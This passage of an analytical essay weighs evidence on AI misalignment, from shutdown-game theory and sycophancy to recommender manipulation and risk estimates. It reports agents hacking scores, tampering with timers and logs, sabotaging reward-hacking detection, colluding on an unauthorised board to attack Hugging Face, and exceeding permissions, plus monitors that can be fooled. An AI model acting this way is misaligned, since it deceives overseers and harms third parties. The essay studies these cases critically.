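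Carey's worked cases use the sign error, and he says that a wrong prior, meaning wrong starting beliefs, causes the same trouble "with trivial modification". In the off-switch game, for example, the robot might start out believing that an action can only be worth 10 or 50 when its true value is −50. If a person then reaches for the switch, the robot will conclude that the person is making a mistake. Evidence can't correct this belief, because it can't raise the probability of a value that the robot considered impossible from the start.

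He concludes that the proof that a machine will respect its shutdown button assumes nearly everything else has worked, whereas engineers want the button for when everything else has failed. He calls such theorems "no substitute for a working shutdown button". Russell seems to accept much of this in his 2026 proposal for a stop code that doesn't depend on the machine's cooperation.

### When there is nothing left to learn

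Yudkowsky's objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference, is more general because it applies even to a machine that isn't faulty at the start. Suppose a machine thinks there are three equally likely things people might want, and it scores 100 for providing the right one and 0 otherwise. If it picks one and acts, it averages 33. Suppose also that letting people switch it off and run things themselves is worth 60 by its own measure, because people know what they want but are worse at getting it. The machine then expects a higher score from being switched off than from guessing.

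But the machine could instead avoid being switched off, keep studying people until it knows which of the three they want, and then provide it, for a value close to 100. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had conceded something like this for a robot that could learn about the person in another way. Yudkowsky adds that a clever machine can foresee that it will eventually know enough, so it has reason to protect itself while it is still uncertain.

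If the machine ends up with the right answer, this may not matter much. Russell himself wouldn't give a toddler control over a self-driving car that knows the way to preschool. The danger is that a flaw in how the machine learns about people leads it to settle on something slightly or grotesquely different from what they want. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Once people have told it that the colour is red, it has no further use for them.

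Russell had several replies:

- Working out a rule by which a machine can learn human preferences is real progress, even if the rule itself has to be right. Writing a correct procedure for square roots is much easier than guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number.
- The paperclip machine could exist only if its designers had given zero probability to everything except paperclips. A sensible designer would start with broad, weak beliefs.
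- "Wait and keep observing" is itself a plan, and a machine that isn't sure people will accept the plan has reason to ask them about it. If it is completely sure that waiting is harmless, he doesn't see the problem.
- A machine whose final idea of human preferences was 0.1% off would still probably do far better for people than they could do alone.

Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops asking when it no longer expects to learn anything useful, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that any learning rule people can now write would settle on values far from human ones, and that a machine acting on those values would destroy everything people care about. If someone found a perfect rule, the machine would be safe to leave in charge but still wouldn't let anyone edit the rule.

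Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, declined to judge between them but thought the dispute depended on whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct. That seems right. Russell's reply about zero probabilities is correct, but Carey's machine reached the same bad outcome because of a single wrong sign, a kind of mistake real designers make. Russell's argument about waiting works well while a machine is still unsure how people will react, and less well once it can predict their reactions. The 0.1% reply is the least convincing because it measures the error in outcomes, and a small error in the objective can produce a large error in the outcome, as in the story of King Midas.

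A machine could learn people's preferences wrongly even with no bug. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that there can be a limit to what a machine infers by watching someone who acts as if it weren't there. Suppose a machine assigns equal probability to a woman wanting only tea and to her liking tea and coffee equally, and she makes tea. She would certainly do that if she wanted only tea, and would do it half the time if she had no preference, so the machine becomes two-thirds sure that she wants only tea, however rational she is. If two goals always lead to the same actions, watching her will never distinguish them. A machine can draw the wrong lesson from a person this way, just as one did from a game in CoinRun. The paper's remedy is for people to choose actions partly to teach, and for the machine to interpret them that way, much as the woman in the 2016 paper made one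 paperclip and one staple.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy add in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions, whether written by people or learned by machines, tend to mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. A machine that watches the grower run her pump every morning may conclude that she values running the pump for its own sake. The agent that hoarded keys made a similar mistake, though it wasn't learning by watching a person.

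### Building houses with AssistanceZero

For years, researchers tested assistance games only on toy problems, usually with about ten possible goals or fewer, in which a robot helped collect lemons or gemstones on a small grid. Larger games seemed to take too much computation to solve, because the machine has to plan while keeping track of every goal the person might have. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, tried a much larger game.

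The researchers used a simplified version of Minecraft, a block-building game. A person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person has the blueprint. Both can place and break blocks. They both earn a point for every change that brings the building closer to the blueprint and lose one for every change that takes it further away. There are more than 10^400 possible houses. The assistant needs to know little about the blueprint to dig out a foundation after the person has marked its outline, but it needs to know a lot to help with decoration.

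An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method built none of the house when paired with a simulated human builder. Laidlaw and colleagues think this happened because, early in training, an assistant that doesn't know the plan mostly places blocks wrongly and loses points, so it learns to do nothing. They also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped slightly. This small change introduced a wrong objective into a project designed to avoid them. They warned that it was dangerous because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

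The successful method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero. A neural network learns to predict what the finished house looks like and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses both predictions to plan. Working with the same simulated builder, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 200 to 158.

The simulated builder matters because an assistant that misunderstands people will help them badly. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 sessions in which five people built houses. In three minutes, real people finished 25% of a house, while a simulated builder trained with reinforcement learning to build well finished 79%. The best simulated builder, which combined imitation of the recorded people with some planning, finished 26%. So the assumption in much of the early theory that people are nearly rational described real builders poorly.

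They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants whose training was modeled on how companies train chatbots. One only learned to predict what a builder would do, as a language model first learns to predict text. The other also learned to copy an expert human helper.

| With the best simulated builder | Builder's actions | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| Builder alone | 245 | none |
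| Assistant that predicts the builder | 240 | 2.3% |
| Assistant that also copies an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Finally, real people built the same house alone and with different helpers. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the copying assistant 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and an expert human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were particularly impressed that it learned from corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high, but after the person broke one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

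This is the best evidence so far that assistance games can work outside toy problems, and the correction of the walls is the behaviour Russell hoped for. It doesn't settle the dispute with Yudkowsky. The blueprint told the researchers exactly and completely what the person wanted, so they could train the assistant on the right answer. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses, so its starting beliefs were about right, and nobody was trying to switch it off. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't fully compare their assistant with RLHF, because they found it hard to judge, for example, whether an assistant that steps left is more helpful than one that steps up.

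### What the laboratories did instead

While researchers were still testing assistance games on grids, companies put learning from human feedback into products that hundreds of millions of people use. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described the standard method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People write examples of good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. People then rank several of the model's answers, and the rest works as it did for the backflip, with a reward model learning to predict the rankings. Raters preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT later that year.

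In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced some of the human judgements with a short list of written principles. A model criticized and rewrote its own answers according to the list, and then a model, instead of people, chose which of two answers fitted the principles better. Like any list of human values, this one leaves things out, but a model that has read a great deal of human writing can fill many of the gaps, which a program that counts tomatoes can't do. This counts against the simplest reading of the books, that anything missing from the instructions is lost.

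RLHF's main fault is that it rewards what people approve of, which isn't always true or good for them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that five leading assistants consistently flattered their users, for example by giving in when users wrongly challenged correct answers. It also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one.

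Suppose raters choose the flattering answer over the honest one only 55% of the time. Under the formula used in the backflip experiment, the reward model learns to score the flattering answer about 0.2 points higher. If training then pushes a model hard towards the higher score, the model will flatter nearly always, rather than 55% of the time.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o praise users so extravagantly that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. This is an ordinary case of objective misspecification, and OpenAI fixed it quickly because people noticed and the model had no way to resist.

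Some versions of the fault are harder to notice. In a 2025 study cited by Laidlaw and colleagues, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. Raters who sampled a few ordinary conversations would probably have missed the manipulation.

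In theory, an assistance game avoids this, because the assistant gains nothing by fooling the person. Laidlaw and colleagues add that RLHF usually trains a model on one reply at a time, which discourages it from asking questions before answering. An assistant rewarded at the end of a conversation would have reason to find out what the person meant.

For a chatbot, however, there is no equivalent of the blueprint. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest writing a large collection of tasks, having one language model play the user and another judge whether the assistant completed the task. This might well reduce flattery, since the judge would have the task to check against and praise wouldn't easily sway it. But the assistant would then learn to satisfy the judge, whose verdicts would need to match what people want. The proposal is most convincing for programming, where tests that the user never sees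 can judge the work, and an assistant would have a reason to look for bugs that the user hadn't noticed.

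## Do failures of ordinary machine-learning systems count as evidence?

Russell and Christian both argue that if a weak program with a slightly wrong objective does something silly, a far more capable program with a similar flaw could do something disastrous. Russell's example is a vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt in order to clean it up again, and Christian's is a boat that circled a lagoon for points.

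A collection of stories isn't enough to support this inference. The small failure and the feared one must have the same cause, that cause must still be at work in more capable systems, and the people who would normally correct the failures must at some point fail to do so. The greenhouse program that emptied the neighbours' well shows how a wrong objective does damage, but it doesn't show that a more capable program would make the same mistake or that the grower would fail to notice.

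In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, the philosopher Leonard Dung (2023) argues explicitly from current failures to future risk. His two examples are language models that confidently state falsehoods or insult people, and game-playing programs that hack their rewards. He concludes that misalignment is hard to detect, predict and fix, that it doesn't depend on one kind of system, and that machine learning produces it by default. He therefore expects more capable systems to be harder to align as well as more harmful when misaligned. He leaves out failures of skill, since a chess program that loses to mediocre players, for example, may simply be bad at chess.

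COMPAS and the word embeddings are weak evidence for Dung's conclusion. Both predicted roughly what their makers had built them to predict, and neither took actions, so neither could find an unexpected route to a goal. The boat is better evidence because it did find one. Dung also says that misalignment tends to make a system less useful, which counts partly against his conclusion, since companies have a strong reason to fix a product that doesn't do its job.

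A failure supports one side only to the extent that the other side thought it less likely. Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance to the view that wrong objectives will eventually cause a catastrophe. Supporters of that view might have been 95% sure that early systems would fail as the boat did. Sceptics who think engineers will find and repair such faults also expect many of them, so they might have been 80% sure. Learning about the boat should then raise the reader's 10% to only about 12%. A fault that came back in more capable systems after engineers had repaired it would be much stronger evidence, because sceptics wouldn't expect it.

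### Russell's claim about social media

Russell's main real-world example is the programs that choose what people see on social media. In a passage of *Human Compatible* that the blogger Bradley Murray reprints in *Algorithms That Change Us*, he says that platforms typically design these programs to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what she sees. Russell says that a program does better "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than to supply what she already likes, because it can then show her things she is likely to click on. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the program can get more clicks by making its users more extreme. Russell lists the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO among the consequences, though he allows that some humans helped.

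This passage contains several claims: platforms reward their programs for clicks; clicks are a poor measure of what users want; a program can earn more clicks by changing its users than by serving them; real programs have learned to do this; and the result is more extreme politics in whole countries. A study can support one of these claims without supporting the others.

The claim about changing users depends on how far ahead the program looks. Suppose a moderate user sees 100 posts a day and clicks on four. If the program showed her angrier posts, she would click on only three a day for the first ten days, but would then come to like them and click on eight. A program that maximizes only the next click will never show her the angry posts. Over 30 days, however, the angry posts earn 190 clicks (30 in the first ten days and 160 in the other twenty), against 120 for leaving her as she is. A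 program that learns from 30-day totals is therefore rewarded for changing her.

Russell helped to test this idea on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which represented each user's tastes as a direction on a circle. All the users started near 130 degrees. Users whose tastes lay near 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, which made them easier to please, and users gradually moved towards tastes that they expected to be easy to satisfy. One recommender picked whatever would work best at the next step, while another used reinforcement learning to do well over the long run. The table shows how well the items users chose matched their tastes, summed over a whole run.

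| Program | Judged by users' tastes at the time | Judged by the tastes they started with | Judged by the tastes they would have had with random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long run, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run program did 31% better than the next-step program when judged by the users' tastes at the time, but its choices were worthless when judged by their original tastes. It had moved users' tastes far from where they began and clustered them in one region. The next-step program did the same to a lesser degree, which suggests that a program can shift tastes without planning to. The penalty in the last row lowered the long-run program's score by about 30% and kept users much closer to their original tastes.

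These results are what Russell's argument predicts, but Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a set-up in which manipulation would be rewarded. They noted that not every real setting would be like this and that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind happens in practice. Their simulation shows that the incentive to manipulate exists if tastes can change and some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, but not how far those conditions hold for people on Facebook.

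### Clicks and what people say they want

A study of real users gives Russell better support on the objective itself. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had selected and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They showed users both sets in random order and asked about each tweet. (Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for two minutes, so its objective was broader than Russell's click-through.)

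The tweets the algorithm chose were angrier than the recent ones by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, its average tweet was angrier than about 68% of the recent tweets. Its tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and users felt worse about their political opponents after reading them, by 0.17. Users liked the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06, but liked its political tweets less than the recent political ones, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so it was apparently showing them political posts that held their attention but that they would rather not have seen. This is an example of objective misspecification in a widely used product.

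The obvious repair is to show people what they say they want, but that objective is also incomplete. Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by whether users said they wanted to see others like them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. Attacks on the user's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, so a platform with millions might do better.

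The users rated tweets at a single point in time, so the study can't show whether the algorithm had changed anyone's tastes. Russell's centre at Berkeley funded the study, but the researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which limits how much their hopes could have influenced the main results.

### Do feeds make people more extreme?

During the 2020 American presidential election, academics worked with Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, on experiments with consenting users. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 people for three months. They reduced the share of posts that the treatment group saw from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups to 36%, compared with 54% in the control group. The treated users saw less uncivil language, but the researchers found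 no measurable effect on eight political attitudes, including hostility towards the other party and ideological extremity. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. People then spent much less time on both platforms, which fits Russell's assumption that the algorithms are good at holding attention. But their polarization and political knowledge did not change significantly over three months.

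These experiments count against the idea that an algorithm quickly makes people more extreme. They are weaker evidence against a slow effect. Suppose an algorithm adds 0.01 standard deviations of hostility between the parties every month, and removing it lowers hostility at the same rate. Three months without it would reduce hostility by 0.03, roughly the smallest change that an experiment of this size could detect. Ten years with it would add 1.2 standard deviations. The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro estimate that such hostility in the United States rose by about 1.1 between 1978 and 2020. But nobody has shown that effects add up like this, and people's views might stop changing after a few weeks.

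An experiment on X (formerly Twitter) suggests another reason why removing an algorithm may do little. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among users who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations. Among users who started on the algorithm, switching it off had no comparable effect on opinions. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off.

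This fits Russell's idea that a feed can change its users lastingly, but it doesn't fit his explanation very well. A program that made users more predictable by making them more extreme should push left-wing users further left and right-wing users further right. Gauthier and colleagues found an average shift in one direction, and neither switch significantly affected hostility between the parties. The shift comes from the roughly 1,200 participants who had been using the time-ordered feed. That feed is not the default on X, so these participants may differ from most users.

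The content of a feed can affect that hostility within days. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange X feeds. It moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes far down the feed for some of the 1,256 participants and added such posts for others. After a week, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both changes are small and have wide margins of error (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming). The researchers compare each to about three years of the usual growth in hostility in the United States.

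Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how often people visited the site, or in how often they liked or reposted posts. Hostile political posts also got no more engagement than moderate political ones, although political posts got more than other posts. This counts against Russell's account, which depends on extremity increasing engagement. It also suggests that platforms could repair this fault with little loss of engagement.

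The most sweeping part of Russell's claim has the least support. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro found that between 1996 and 2012 polarization in the United States grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet and social media. Polarization also didn't rise consistently in other countries as people there took up the same platforms. Feeds may have made polarization worse since then, but they can't be the main cause of a trend that began decades before them.

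Russell is right that companies gave very influential programs a poor objective, and the programs probably influence people's views. But nobody has shown that a real feed earns more clicks by making its users easier to predict, so feeds are poor evidence that machines will manipulate people to secure their rewards.

### Agents that cheat on their tasks

Language-model agents more closely resemble the machines in the three books. Such an agent is a language model that can take many steps on a computer, such as running programs and editing files. As Ord noted, companies now train these agents partly by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

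METR is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), it reported that OpenAI's o3 hacked its score in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) at one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set. METR thought this was probably because agents could see the whole scoring program in the first set. In one case, o3 was supposed to make a program run faster but tampered with the timer instead. When METR asked o3 whether a hack of this kind fitted the user's intentions, it answered no all ten times.

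That last result bears on the sceptics' claim that an intelligent machine would know what people meant. The model could tell what the user meant, at least when asked, but it still cheated. This is Russell's distinction between understanding a goal and pursuing it, and o3 illustrates it better than his imaginary robots do.

A year later, the problem persisted in more capable models. In a June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the task or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power, the behaviour Bostrom and Ord feared most.

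Learning to cheat can also lead a model to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. For instance, when they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

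MacDiarmid and colleagues then tried two repairs. The first, ordinary training on human feedback, made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so testing it only in conversation would have missed the problem. For the second, they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Their explanation is that the model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that permission broke the association.

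This experiment shows a way for small failures to lead to large ones, which arguments from small failures usually lack. A minor fault led to more serious ones in the same model, so nobody had to imagine a more capable boat. But the researchers had supplied the instructions for cheating and picked vulnerable tasks, so the study shows that this can happen, not how often it does. They also found a fix, and sceptics would say that fixing such faults is ordinary engineering.

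### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from an investigation METR published in August, summarised in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

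One of the investigators was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the entire test. They then spent days working together on ways to make the scorer accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. METR judged that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

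If METR is right about the motive, this is the clearest real case so far of the kind of reasoning Russell illustrates with his coffee robot. Nobody had given the agents the goal of getting into Hugging Face or altering records. The agents did both as steps towards a good score. The incident also counts against Pinker's point that engineers test their machines before giving them any power, because the harm happened during a test.

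These agents were taking a hacking test, though, so the surprising parts were the target they chose and their cooperation. An assistant that answers customers' questions may be much less likely to do anything similar. Getting a good score is also a narrow aim, and METR's account of the motive does not include a wish to stay switched on or hold power after the test.

The evidence has limits too. According to the investigators' opening statement, reprinted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI could remove material from what they published, although they say nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. noze reports that they were not paid and that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. An investigator who relies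 on agents' own records is relying partly on evidence written by the subjects of the investigation.

People did correct the fault, but slowly. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in response.

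### Faults that engineers find and repair

Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

A sceptic can reasonably count this as a success. The company looked for a dangerous fault, found it before the public had access to the model, and gave up a product launch because of it. Other cases fit this reading too. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, MacDiarmid and colleagues found a simple instruction that stopped cheating from spreading, and the Hugging Face attack ended without a catastrophe like those in the three books.

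But the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra was closely related to the one that had embarrassed OpenAI in July, when its agents went far beyond what they had permission to do. The company had every reason to remove it from its next model, yet it still appeared in tests. This is some evidence that such faults persist as models improve. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders knew how much of the training took place before OpenAI learned of the attack.

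A long list of repaired faults doesn't show that few remain, because it leaves out the ones engineers missed. Two teams working separately can roughly estimate how many remain. Suppose one team finds 40 faults in a system and the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second team found 60% of the first team's faults, so it probably finds about 60% of all faults, which puts the total at about 50. Together the teams have found 46 and missed about four. If only ten faults are on both lists, the same reasoning gives a total of about 120, of which the teams have missed about 60.

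This method fails if some faults are hard for everyone to find. If a system behaves well whenever it recognises a test, both teams would miss the same faults. Their lists would then overlap a lot, and the estimated number of faults would be too low.

Testing whether repairs last would separate the two readings better. Suppose a company trains the cheating out of one model, and independent testers then give its more capable successor new tasks that allow cheating. Those who expect catastrophe might put the chance that the cheating returns at 80%, and sceptics might put it at 30%. The reader who started at 10% should move to about 23% if it returns and to about 3% if it doesn't. The boat example could not move anyone that far, because both sides expected that kind of failure.

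Nobody has yet published a clean version of this comparison. METR found cheating in 2025 and again in 2026, but the agents, tasks and safeguards all changed in between. A good comparison would need the same testers to run several generations of models on tasks the companies had not seen. The testers would also have to watch for agents that resist correction or keep access they no longer need, because those failures would connect cheating on a test to losing control.

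Even a steady fall in cheating could mean that the repairs work or that the models have become better at hiding it, as Bostrom's treacherous turn would predict. At present, people can partly tell the difference by reading the models' reasoning. METR found in June that the most advanced models still reasoned in ordinary language on hard tasks, so monitoring this reasoning was likely to work. It also found that the monitoring systems companies actually used caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. If agents stop cheating and also stop dwelling on the scorer in their written reasoning, the repair is probably genuine, but the improvement will be much harder to trust if it comes just as the reasoning becomes unreadable.

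## How likely and how soon: the books' estimates and what followed

Of the three authors, only Ord estimates the danger, putting the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10. Russell lists the discoveries that researchers still have to make, but declines to forecast when superintelligent machines will arrive and gives no probability of disaster. Christian gives no figure either.

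Ord's estimate for AI has drawn the most argument, partly because it is much larger than his others. In his 2024 talk, he restated his estimates of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. In the book, he asks readers to treat the figures as orders of magnitude and says that each could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, that means about 3% to 30%. He also assumes that people will respond to the danger, so he would expect a higher risk if nobody did. He doesn't specify whether the AI figure covers only an AI that seizes power or also a gradual shift to an AI-controlled future.

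Ord calls his method very rough. He bases his 1 in 2 chance of AGI within the century on what he takes to be the expert community's view. He offers little support for the 1 in 5 chance that catastrophe would follow, beyond saying that it would be no great surprise if such systems took over our future, given how hard it looks to align them.

### The 2016 survey

Ord takes the experts' view mainly from a 2016 survey by Katja Grace, of the research project AI Impacts, and her colleagues. They asked 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 352 replied. Ord reports, in the passage quoted in *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, that the researchers' average answer was a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061.

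The answers depended heavily on the question. Grace's group asked some of the researchers about occupations instead of tasks, and their average answer was a 10% chance by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2138. A machine that can do every task can also do every job, so the dates for occupations should be no later than those for tasks, but the 50% date was 77 years later. Ord reports this in an endnote and warns that the 2061 estimate for tasks may be "quite unstable". The researchers also gave later dates when asked for the probability by a given year than when asked for the year at a given probability. Respondents from Asia expected machines to surpass people at every task in about 30 years, and North Americans in about 74.

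One of the researchers' forecasts was too cautious. They expected AI to write a good high-school essay around 2026, but chatbots could do it by 2023.

Ord's estimate of one in two for the century to about 2120 is closer to the version of the question in his endnote than to the one in his main text. If the chance of success is the same every year, the total for the main-text version, which reaches 50% in 2061, reaches about 80% by 2120. The total for the endnote version, which reaches 50% only in 2138, is about 45% by 2120. The same assumption puts the 10% dates at about 2023 and 2035, close to the researchers' 2025 and 2036.

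The survey's figure for the second step is much lower than Ord's. Grace's group told the researchers to assume that the machines would exist, and half of them put the chance that the long-term result would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" at 5% or more. A typical researcher's answer was 1 in 20, compared with Ord's 1 in 5. The table shows the product of the two steps' probabilities.

| Chance of AGI by 2120 | Total risk if catastrophe then has a 1 in 5 chance | Total risk if it has a 1 in 20 chance |
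|---|---|---|
| 45% (the occupations question, extended) | 9% | 2.3% |
| 50% (Ord) | 10% | 2.5% |
| 80% (the tasks question, extended) | 16% | 4% |
| 100% | 20% | 5% |

If AGI becomes nearly certain and Ord's second figure stays fixed, his total doubles to 1 in 5. But the second figure affects the total more than the date does. If Ord had taken both numbers from the researchers, his total would have been about 1 in 40. He could fairly reply that few of them had studied the problem, though that is also a reason to doubt their dates.

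Ord uses the survey most convincingly to answer Etzioni, who had called the danger "very much a fringe argument". The survey shows that it wasn't, since 48% of the researchers wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority and only 12% wanted it lowered. Ord adds that 70% agreed with Russell's broad argument for why advanced AI might be a risk, but this makes them sound more worried than they were. The 70% includes the 31% of respondents who thought Russell had pointed to a moderately important problem, and only about 8% of respondents thought it more valuable to work on than the field's other problems.

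Grace and her colleagues ran a larger survey in 2023, with 2,778 researchers. The date for a 50% chance had moved earlier, to 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. The typical estimate of the chance of an extremely bad result remained 5%, despite years of rapid progress. The wording of the question still affected the answers. One group gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Another gave a median of 10% for the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause such an outcome, although this is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction.

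### Critics of the 1 in 10

One critic of *The Precipice* complained that nobody could check Ord's figure. Ord says in the book that his numbers don't simply sum up the arguments in his chapters, because he knows more about the risks than he could fit into a few pages. The critic therefore broke the risk from AI into four steps and put a number on each:

- people develop AGI within the century (50%);
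- it gains enough power to dominate humanity (10%);
- it has a reason to do so (10%);
- the result is extinction or permanent control (10%).

These multiply to 1 in 2,000, which is 200 times lower than Ord's estimate. The critic warned readers not to take the numbers very seriously. Ord and the critic both start from even odds of AGI, so they disagree about the other three steps, which would need to average about 58% each to produce Ord's estimate.

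Another reader put different numbers on the same four steps and got about 1.2%. When this reader considered many AI systems cooperating to take power, instead of one system with a decisive lead, the total rose to about 8%. This almost sevenfold difference between scenarios is a good reason to distrust any single estimate made by multiplying guesses.

The two also differed greatly on the last step. The critic thought an AI in charge might change its goals, as people do, so bad rule might not last. The other reader gave a 99% chance that it would last, because a system hostile enough to subjugate people was unlikely to become kind later. The other reader seems closer to the truth on this point, since people would have lost the means to push the AI in a better direction.

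The critic also doubted that AI researchers are especially good at predicting AI, and recalled the field's inflated hopes in the 1950s, 1960s and 1980s. This is a fair objection to the 2061 date. But the critic made a kind of forecast too, by treating the real world's lack of a clear measure of success as an obstacle for methods that had mastered Atari games. In 2020 the second reader bet that AI would work well without such a measure within five years, and concluded in March 2023 that ChatGPT had settled the question.

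The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the reasoning behind the third step. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he argues that the leading mathematical results on this question, including one by Alex Turner and colleagues, face five challenges. These results are meant to prove that agents with a wide range of goals will tend to seek power. Thorstad has separately pointed out that almost any agent, even a toddler or a toad, would find its goals easier to reach with more power. It doesn't follow that the agent is disposed to try to disempower humanity, because that also depends on the downsides and the chance of success.

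This is a strong objection to any argument that goes straight from "power would help" to "it will seize power", as Ord's short account nearly does. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence against the objection, since those agents took access that would help them. But they did so to get a better test score, which is far from showing that an AI would try to rule everyone.

Thorstad also argues that if Ord's high estimate is right, the case for reducing existential risk is weaker than it would be at a lower risk. *Summary*, a short account of his paper *High risk, low reward*, explains the argument by supposing that every century carries the same risk. Humanity can expect to survive about five more centuries at Ord's total of 1 in 6 from all causes, and 99 at 1 in 100. Removing this century's risk entirely would add one century in either case. But cutting it by a single percentage point would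 add only 0.06 of a century in the first case, and a whole century in the second.

Ord avoids this problem because he doesn't think the risk will stay the same. According to the newsletter Future Matters, many writers, including Ord, think it will fall to nearly zero if humanity gets through the next few centuries. The value of acting now then also depends on that forecast of a safer future, and the 1 in 10 estimate is not evidence for it.

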